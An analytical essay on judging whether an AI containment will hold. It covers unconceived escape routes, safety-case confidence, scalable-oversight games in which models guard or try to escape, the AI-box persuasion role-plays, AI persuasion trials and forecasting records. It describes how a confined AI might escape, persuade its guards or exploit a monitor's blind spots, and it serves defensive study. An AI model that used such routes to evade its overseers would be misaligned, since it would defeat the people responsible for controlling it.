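In Bayesian reasoning, people give each hypothesis a probability and revise it as evidence arrives. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so someone who divides the full 100% among the hypotheses she has thought of leaves nothing for any others. The statistician G. A. Barnard objected in a 1962 discussion, reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), that "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". The usual remedy is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that all the others on the list are false.

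Ruling out familiar explanations can make an unfamiliar one more likely. A doctor gives three illnesses a 30% chance each and keeps 10% for an illness she has not thought of. Tests rule out two of the three. If the results were equally likely under the remaining illness and an unlisted one, the probability of the remaining illness rises to 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, and the probability of an unlisted illness rises from 10% to 25%.

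An assessor can reason about a container in much the same way. Suppose she attributes 30% of the risk to each of routes A, B and C, and 10% to routes she has not listed. Blocking the three known routes removes at most 90% of the risk, and further work on them will not reduce the 10% from unlisted routes. If the system can change its approach, even 90% is too optimistic, because blocking its easiest routes gives it a reason to look harder for others.

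Samuel Ruhmkorff, a philosopher of science, shows in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* how a large catch-all limits confidence. Let *H* be the best available theory and *C* the catch-all. If scientists eliminate every other theory but have no evidence against *C*, the probability of *H* becomes:

P(*H*) / [P(*H*) + P(*C*)]

If the catch-all started out as likely as the best theory, scientists could not raise the best theory's probability above about one half without evidence against the catch-all. Such evidence is hard to find because nobody has stated the theory it would count against. This problem also arises in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines different views of consciousness to estimate whether AI systems are conscious. The paper considers reserving some probability for an unknown theory, but finds no clear way to decide how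 much to give it or what it would predict. It advises caution because its results reflect only current theories.

Assessors can sometimes better estimate how many routes they have missed by comparing independent searches. Suppose two red teams each find ten routes, and eight appear on both lists. The second team found 80% of the first team's routes, so its own ten seem to be about 80% of all the routes there are. That suggests a total of about 10/0.8, or 12.5, and the teams have already found 12 between them.

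This is useful evidence that few ordinary routes remain, but it assumes that the teams search independently and that every route is about equally easy to find. A route that depends on an idea neither team has would appear on neither list, and the estimate would still be 12.5. A more capable system is dangerous partly because it may have such ideas.

### Rivals that scientists had not conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that the catch-all deserves a high probability, at least in fundamental science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how theories of motion passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and on to modern physics. At each stage, the available evidence also supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived. He concludes that today's best theories probably also have "unconceived alternatives",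 rivals that nobody has thought of and that the evidence supports equally well. He concedes that history offers only fallible evidence for them.

In 1993, before Stanford made this argument, the philosopher Philip Kitcher addressed a related worry, that a theory may have unknown rivals that make exactly the same predictions. He asked doubters to "give us a rival explanation", which scientists would then consider if it was serious. This is a sensible rule for research, because scientists gain nothing by abandoning a successful theory for an unnamed rival. But it is a bad rule for approving a dangerous system, because critics would have to find an escape route before the developer had to show that the container was safe.

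Ruhmkorff argues in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Stanford gives no evidence that plausible rivals to current theories probably exist. He says the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing such rivals when they do exist. If a man often overlooks his keys on the kitchen table, he has reason to distrust a quick glance that doesn't find them, but this does not show that they are there now. Likewise, the record of missed theories is a reason to distrust a search that found no way out of a container, but it does not give the probability of an escape.

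Ruhmkorff thinks scientists may eventually get evidence that they have run out of plausible rivals to their theories, such as theories remaining stable for generations while people try hard to replace them. He compares today's scientists to masons who start a cathedral they will not live to see finished, and tentatively argues that they may reasonably be more optimistic or more pessimistic in the meantime. That freedom suits researchers, who mostly risk their own time, but an AI developer who chooses optimism puts other people at risk. Waiting is also less informative for AI, since ten years without an escape by one system is little evidence about a more capable successor.

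An adversary who knows the assessors' list can deliberately choose a route that is not on it, whereas the laws of nature are not selected for being ones that scientists have overlooked. A single missing route may therefore matter more to an assessor than many missing theories matter to a physicist. However, an assessor may need much less than a true theory. Stanford would still trust many observable predictions of theories he does not believe. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, although physicists have replaced it as a fundamental theory. Similarly, a well-tested limit on what a device transmits can still hold if the theory behind it is replaced, as long as the system cannot create conditions that nobody tested.

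### Planning for "none of the above"

Standard decision theory assumes that the decision-maker can list every state of the world that could occur, and it does not address unconceived alternatives, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. Learning from experience does not necessarily help. In the basic model in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent whose beliefs have failed repeatedly still acts with certainty that the truth is among the possibilities she now has in mind. The paper then adds an agent who knows she may be missing something but cannot say what.

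Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, develop a theory of choice for such an agent. In one example, a captain can sail from Spain to India around the Cape of Good Hope or try an unfamiliar route to the west. She knows that on either route she could arrive safely or sink. Karni and Vierø add a third outcome, "none of the above". Each state of the world specifies an outcome for both routes, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, and she can fully describe only four of them.

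The captain may be sure that the familiar route holds no surprises and still think that the western one might lead to something she cannot describe. She can also assign a value to the unknown, low if she fears it or high if it excites her. Her belief and that value together can lead her to prefer the familiar route. An assessor could use the same reasoning to prefer a simple container with a long record to a new one that looks better on every known test.

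When people discover a new possible outcome, they must assign it a probability. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that the old possibilities should keep their probabilities relative to one another. Suppose an assessor gives a confined system a 94% chance of causing no harm, a 2% chance of leaking data and a 4% chance of doing something she cannot describe. She then learns that the system could also damage the machine it runs on. Under the rule, "no harm" must stay 47 times as likely as "leaks data".

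She could give the new outcome 1% and lower "none of the above" to 3%, reasoning that less is now left to discover. If the surprise has shaken her confidence, she could instead give the new outcome 2% and double "none of the above" to 8%, which would lower "no harm" to about 88.1% and "leaks data" to about 1.9%. Both responses obey the rule, so following it keeps her consistent but doesn't determine how much probability she should give to outcomes she hasn't thought of.

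Even the consistency rule is disputed. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that a general version of the rule fails and that no plausible restriction would repair it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes Mahtani's examples to show that theorists must explain how a person's set of possibilities changes before they explain how their probabilities should change. A practical worry is that if the surprise shows that engineers misunderstood the machine, the assessor should also trust the existing blocks less, and the ratio of 47 to 1 should change.

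A more capable adversary poses a more serious problem for the model. Karni and Vierø distinguish new consequences, such as an unknown disease, from new acts, such as travelling by jet. They leave anticipating new acts to later work, but an inventive system would contribute mostly new acts. The captain's unknown outcome also does not depend on anyone trying to defeat her.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) comes closer to the assessor's position. It models a principal who offers a contract to an agent aware of kinds of cost that she has never considered. She may suspect she has missed one, but cannot know which. The best she can do is allow for every type of agent she has thought of. Outside the model, she might consult other experts or reward people for sharing what they know. An assessor can do the same, but the confined system may be the only one that knows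 about the missing route, and it may have a reason not to reveal it.

### How small doubts add up

A safety case can also fail through many small doubts about things its developers did consider. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined this using Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases and judging confidence in them. They took a small part of a cyber misuse case, meant to show that an AI system would not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. The claim in this part is that, if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days.

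Three claims support this. Monitoring detects every new attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and they take the system offline within another day. Each claim contributes two components: the strength of its evidence and the assumption that justifies relying on that evidence. The seventh component is the assumption that the three claims together establish the conclusion.

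Barrett, Fox and colleagues asked how confident a developer would have to be in each component to have 95% confidence in the whole. If the components are independent, one can multiply their probabilities. With the same probability *p* for each:

*p*<sup>7</sup> = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 0.9927

The other method adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a component is 1 − *p*:

7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

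Either way, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. The paper treats independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding the doubts does not require it, because the chance that at least one component fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. The sum therefore gives a cautious lower limit on confidence. If the seven always failed together, for example, the total doubt would be only about 0.7%.

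Confidence in the conclusion falls quickly when the evidence is weaker. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three claims, along with some doubt about the other components. The product method gave about 20% confidence in the conclusion, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

Even 95% leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the argument fails. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, a developer who wanted an overall risk below one in a million would have to show that the chance of harm after a failure was below one in 50,000. If the developer couldn't show that harm was unlikely after a failure, the total doubt across the seven components would have to be below one in a million, or about one in seven million for each.

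With numbers like these, a developer who breaks a vague claim into several carefully supported steps can also end up with lower calculated confidence than one who leaves it vague. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a manual adjustment for this, and recommend using such figures mainly for less critical systems. Some safety cases do not assess confidence at all. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the Google DeepMind case it covers did not analyze how much confidence its claims needed.

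Independent supporting arguments would considerably raise overall confidence. If either of two arguments is enough to establish safety, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Reaching 95% confidence overall requires only about 77.6% confidence in each argument, because 0.224 × 0.224 ≈ 0.05. If each argument has seven equally strong components, 96.4% confidence in each component is enough.

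Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider in which each argument covers some of the risk that remains if the one before it fails. Physicists first argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes should keep an electric charge, and it would be evidence of safety that similar charged black holes made by cosmic rays are stopped. If that was wrong too, observations of dense stars suggested that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

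The benefit depends on the arguments not sharing a flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake that defeats both safety arguments at once, such as a wrong assumption about the hardware. The chance that both fail is then about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or 1.25%, and adding more arguments with the same flaw cannot bring the chance that all of them fail below 1%. Two teams with the same training may share a blind spot, and a single ability of the AI can defeat separate arguments, just as it can defeat separate layers of containment. A capability gap therefore makes independence, the assumption the calculation relies on most, particularly hard to justify.

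The hardest doubts are about attacks nobody has described. In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine the safety case if upheld. The developer has to resolve each defeater or assess and accept the risk it leaves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that this requirement becomes circular for novel attacks. The case relies on monitoring because nobody can assess novel attacks in advance, but assessing the doubt about the monitoring requires some idea of which novel attacks it might miss. They suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from surprises.

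*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly treats listing every hazard before operation as infeasible for AI. It proposes continuing to test, investigate and update the safety case as new hazards appear. This works well when the first surprise is small enough to learn from, but offers much less protection if that surprise could be an irreversible escape.

### Humility in both directions

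All of these methods assign some probability to people having missed something. The resulting argument from epistemic humility is usually directed at people who build containers, but it applies equally to people who are certain that containers will fail. They may have overlooked a barrier, a simpler design or a weakness in the AI system. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument tends to raise very low estimates of a risk and lower very high ones.

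An optimist might put the chance that a container fails at 0.1%, and a pessimist might put it at 99.9%. Suppose each accepts a 10% chance that their own argument is flawed, and would put the chance of failure at 50% if it were. The optimist's estimate then rises to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%, and the pessimist's falls to about 94.9%. Each estimate has moved about five percentage points, but they are still about 90 points apart.

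The two corrections do not cancel when someone has to make a decision. Let *B* be the benefit of running the system if the container holds, *L* the loss if it fails, and *p* the chance that it fails. Running the system is worthwhile, on average, if:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1%. The optimist would approve the system at 0.1% but should refuse it at 5.1%. The pessimist should refuse it at both 99.9% and 94.9%. Shifting both estimates by five percentage points out of humility changes only the optimist's decision, because the limit is close to zero when the loss is so much larger than the benefit.

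*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that even a low probability of disaster deserves attention when the disaster would be large enough. The paper compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers also lacked large statistical trials. The paper argues that when people cannot avoid a choice, they have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

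One objection is that if a tiny chance of disaster were enough to forbid something, an imaginative critic could forbid almost anything. Ord and colleagues consider someone who drops a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects this to the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks balance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI in general, but it does not show that a particular container has a substantial chance of failing.

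Refusing to run a system can also do harm that nobody has foreseen. A medical discovery may come too late, or a less careful developer may run a similar system first. People who count unknown losses from running the system should also count unknown losses from refusing to run it, and the limit may then be well above 1%. The strongest reason for treating the two differently is that people can usually reverse a refusal but may be unable to recover a system that has copied itself elsewhere. That reason is weaker if waiting also causes permanent losses, as when patients die before a treatment arrives.

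Because the burden of proof falls on the developer, an assessor can refuse a system without sharing the pessimist's confidence. But someone who claims that no container could ever work, and that people should therefore stop trying to build one, has to prove that much stronger claim, and humility is a good reason to doubt it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, piloted a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument well enough to act on it. One of their tests used the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that even very uncertain arguments need evidence, though it may have to come from theory and structural reasoning instead of direct measurements. Pessimistic arguments therefore face the same kind of scrutiny as optimistic ones. They also suggested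 that an inability to understand highly advanced AI may itself be informative. An assessor can treat it as a reason to withhold approval even if nobody can turn it into a probability.

None of this counts against building the container. If a company is going to run a system with a 10% chance of causing serious harm, a container that prevents the harm half the time reduces the risk to 5%. But if having the container leads the company to run a system that would have a 30% chance of causing the same harm without it, the risk is 15%, which is higher than the 10% from running the first system without a container.

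## Experiments in which the weaker side oversees or opposes the stronger

Most of the probabilities in such calculations are guesses, because nobody has a record of superhuman systems trying to escape confinement. But games, oversight experiments and arguments in which a weaker player faces a stronger one show how often the weaker side succeeds and what helps it, under the conditions the experimenters chose.

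### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure differences in ability with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If the stronger player's rating is *S* and the weaker player's is *W*, the weaker player's expected score per game is:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*S* − *W*)/400</sup>)

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points the exponent is 1, so *E* = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. With a gap of 800 points, *E* = 1/101, or about 1%. A score of 1/11 could mean one win in eleven games, or two draws and no wins. Chess scores these results equally, but a guard who only has to keep a system contained might much prefer the draws.

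### AI models that guard other AI models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied this formula to AI models overseeing other AI models. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". They gave every model one rating for each role, then compared these with a rough measure of its general ability, its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

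They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. A model below some level cannot play at all, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above that level, its skill rises roughly linearly with ability until it plays perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game that has a known winning strategy. A more intelligent opponent has no advantage over a Guard that plays perfectly, just as it would have none over a person who has mastered tic-tac-toe.

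The four main games are more complex. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

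| Game | Does general ability help the Guard? | Does it help the Houdini? | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Yes | Hardly | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Yes | Yes, but less | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Very little | A lot | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Yes | Hardly | 9.4% |

The gap here is in general ability, not skill at the game, so the closeness of 9.4% to the 9% in the chess example is a coincidence. Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates from the fitted lines for nested oversight rather than observing them. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

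Nesting can raise the chance of successful oversight, but too many steps can lower it. Suppose a Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Against a Houdini 400 points more able, the Guard is 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. With one model in between, each Guard faces a Houdini only 200 points more able, so it is 100 points ahead and succeeds 64% of the time. Both steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41%. With four steps of 100 points each, each step succeeds 76% of the time, but the chance that all four succeed is only 33%.

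The calculation also assumes that each successful step produces an overseer people can trust, but catching a model in a game of Mafia does not make that model trustworthy.

Success rates differ between the games partly because guessing works better in some than in others. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. In those three, success seems to depend on which side the task favours at the start and which side gains more from extra ability. Wargames has the lowest success rate even though its Guards improve with ability and its Houdinis hardly do, presumably because the Guards start well behind.

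Backdoor Code favours the Guard at first. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win clearly more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% seems to depend on extending the fitted lines to stronger systems than the ones tested. The more able Houdinis won more often because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better. A line fitted to that kind of improvement may not predict well how systems will perform once their faults already work reliably.

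Engels and colleagues acknowledge that acting out an escape in a game is very different from escaping. In Wargames, a model can "succeed" by convincing the narrator with a plan it could never carry out.

### People checking a model's answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) raise another doubt about Debate in *Confirmation bias*. The judges improved while the questions stayed equally hard, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. Such knowledge would not help with questions that are too hard for any available judge.

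In the first of their own two studies, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, before and after questioning an AI model. They knew the model was usually right, and it answered three of the four questions correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

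Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but they were right more often when the model was wrong. Those cases matter most to someone checking a dangerous system. However, the benefit appeared only in an exploratory analysis and did not recur in the second study, which tried a different kind of help.

In that study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. All saw the model's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also got a list of things to check, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Ten others who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%.

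The freelancers' research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. An assessor who has already seen a system's answer that its container is safe could make the same mistake, and a longer review might then strengthen a false belief.

In an earlier, more encouraging study, people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that some of this success probably came from people knowing things the model did not. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

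These participants were mostly non-experts, and the models they used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for a non-expert to notice.

### Chess with missing pieces

A common reply to worries about superior intelligence is that a large enough material advantage will beat it. Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, can test this claim.

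*When do brains beat brawn in chess* reports on games that its writer, an amateur rated about 1100, played against Stockfish 14, a program whose estimated rating is 3549. In ordinary games, the Elo formula predicts that the amateur would score about one point per 1.3 million games. The amateur won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, about half when it played without its two bishops, and about 2% when it played without one rook. By the same formula, the missing queen was worth roughly 2,800 rating points.

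The writer concluded that some imbalances are too great for any intelligence to overcome. This is true in chess, where a player with only a king can never give checkmate. But the experiment was a poor guide to how large the imbalance has to be. Readers pointed out that Stockfish selects moves that work best against perfect replies, not moves that would tempt an amateur into a mistake.

Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against opponents that imitate strong humans. At knight odds, the program starts without one knight. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the program Komodo Dragon had earlier won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at these odds. At the same odds and time limit, the new Leela won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman,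 drew 2 and lost 2.

In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela chess bots, reports on their three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Nakamura drew the match at queen odds, in which the bot starts without its queen, lost 14–2 at knight odds and lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

In another challenge, Leela played without its queen while its opponents gave up only a knight. The first strong titled player to score more than half the points over 30 fast games would win $300. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

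An amateur rated 1100 beat the chess engine Stockfish when it started without its queen. A reader of that experiment quoted Kaufman's estimate that, with about five minutes per player, someone needs a rating between 2300 and 2400 to break even at the same odds with Leela, which had trained to exploit human mistakes. Likewise, a safety margin measured against one AI system may be far too small for another that has learned how its overseers think.

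Some of the difference comes from how much time the humans have to think. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes 31 games at rook odds in which each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The humans, whose average rating was 2166, won 5 games, drew 8 and lost 18. Leela performed at a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters, so slow play helped the humans by about 600 points. In every game a human won, their accuracy score was at least 97%.

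In chess the faster player has to wait its turn, but a reader of the Stockfish experiment pointed out that elsewhere a fast AI could make a thousand moves for each one of ours. Designers can restore some of the guards' advantage by making a confined system wait for a reply before acting again.

Players can also aim for a draw, which Leela often accepts when it is far behind. In the discussion of Nakamura's match, a forum member rated 2082, far below Nakamura, posted three games in which Leela started without a rook. He drew all three by keeping the position closed and moving his pieces back and forth. This is encouraging for a guard who only needs nothing to happen. But Leela accepts these draws because half a point is a good result for a player missing a rook, and a system that gains nothing by staying in its container has no similar reason to stop trying to escape.

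*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that odds chess could be a "tiny analogue" of confining AI researchers, though its writer doubts that it settles the main disagreements about control. One reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. Removing those pieces left Leela with so few possible moves near the end that the reader could check each one for danger.

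### A superhuman program with a blind spot

In the board game Go, the weaker side has won without any handicap. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength by leading it into serious mistakes, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

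Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

KataGo normally beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle because they rank players by a single number. A capability gap measured as one number can therefore hide a particular weakness in the stronger system.

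Programs like KataGo learn mainly by playing against themselves. KataGo's main developer explained in the comments on the Stockfish experiment that this tends to remove tricks, because when one works too well, the same network learns to avoid it. But the program cannot learn to avoid a trick that never comes up in training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending Go programs. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

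The Go results refute the claim that a stronger player must have anticipated everything. They are less reassuring for people guarding a new system, because the attacker's designers could let it practise against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked. The guards may not have that opportunity, and the system may change. A safety case can rely on a system's blind spot only if somebody has found it and shown that it is still there.

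A monitor's blind spots can also help the confined system. Even if a superhuman AI monitors the container, a less capable system inside may find something that the monitor reliably gets wrong.

### Can the system talk its way out?

In 2002, Yudkowsky began a series of role-plays to try to answer this question. One person played a confined AI and another played the Gatekeeper, who could release the AI just by agreeing to. They talked by text for at least two hours. The AI player could not offer real-world rewards, and the Gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none.

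Yudkowsky played the AI five times, against people who were confident they would not let it out. He persuaded the first three and failed with the last two. The players agreed not to reveal what they had said, so outsiders know only the results.

Both players in the AI-box games were human, so the games cannot show that a much more intelligent being can win with very few means of acting, although a commenter on the Stockfish experiment thought they did. There were also only five games. Even if the players had been a random sample, three successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and no Gatekeeper was guarding anything dangerous. Without transcripts, nobody can check whether the winning arguments would have worked on someone guarding a real danger.

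The role-plays show that people can misjudge their own resistance to persuasion, but recent trials provide much better evidence about AI systems.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. AI systems moved their ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared, chosen the topics and stood to win cash prizes. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

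The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional fundraisers by about 7p, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

One test by Hackenburg and colleagues is directly useful to people who design containers. They restricted an AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, to match the coached debaters. This eliminated the AI's advantage over the debaters, which seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it could supply. Nobody had to foresee the AI's arguments for the restriction to work. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, so the restriction only reduced the risk.

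Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about a guard who can release a system in a few seconds, because the persuasion only has to last long enough for him to do it.

Persuasion was much weaker when the AI had to hide it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group kept an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

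Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, though the 0.034 shift on the full opinion scale was just large enough to detect.

One reason for the difference is that 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. Even among those whose chatbot argued its side, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. The group as a whole was also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them.

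Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions, so a more determined attempt might do better. A guard whose job is to question the system about its container also helps it more than an ordinary user would, because he provides the long, relevant conversation that rarely happened in the trial. Designers could instead have people who cannot open the container do the questioning.

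No participant in either trial had orders to refuse, and changing an opinion or giving away part of £1 is much easier than breaking a serious rule. But averages reveal little about the most persuadable guard. If 20 guards can each release the system alone, and each has a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. If release requires two particular guards to agree, the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. This assumes the guards decide independently, but an argument that persuades one may well persuade the other.

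### Playing outside the rules

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic versions of their games could estimate the chance of losing control of a powerful AI. They also consider what happens when the contest repeats. If each round has a chance *p* of a permanent failure, the chance of still being in control after *n* rounds is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the chance of failure in each round is *p* = 1%, the chance that the Guard holds in every round falls below a half after 69 rounds. A Guard that does very well in a tournament could therefore be a bad choice for a container that has to hold every day. The formula assumes that rounds are independent, but real guards and systems may both learn from earlier attempts.

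An assessor who uses a game's failure rate as *p* also has to assume that the system will play that game. A rating measures success under fixed rules, and the rules of chess guarantee that a player who starts without a queen cannot simply put it back on the board. Designers who deny an AI system a tool have no such guarantee, so they have to show that the system cannot get the tool some other way.

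This limits how well the results carry over to a rich domain, where the known rules do not exclude every dangerous outcome. An assessor cannot convert a 400-point gap into a 9% chance that a container will hold, or use queen odds to work out how many guards it needs. She can test the conditions that helped the weaker side, such as slow turns, short messages and fewer possible moves, on the system she has. The tests will show how the system performs while those restrictions hold, but no win rate measures whether it can get around them.

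## How well people have foreseen AI capabilities and confinement failures

People can now compare past forecasts of AI capabilities, and engineers' past judgments about which barriers would hold, with what happened. An assessor needs both kinds of prediction to be right, because how strict a container should be depends on how capable the system will be, and whether it works depends on which barriers hold.

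### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the 38 of the 172 questions that now have answers.

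The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three standard tests of AI systems, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

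In the same tournament, the experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the actual figure was about 10,000. So a general habit of underestimating technology doesn't explain the errors about AI.

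Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. An assessor's record can likewise look good because failures are rare. If a container fails in one month out of a hundred, an assessor who predicts every month that it will hold is right 99% of the time but gives no warning of the failure. Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risks, so the results do not help anyone choose between optimists and pessimists.

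Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a later survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
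| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts are good overall, and much better than the tournament's, though they looked only one year ahead instead of three. But the forecasters underestimated two of the abilities that matter most to a safety case. They were 20 points too low on computer security. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

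Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a security test because the scores would attract scrutiny. They were wrong about how companies would behave, not about AI. An assessor who relies on published results also has to guess which results companies choose to publish.

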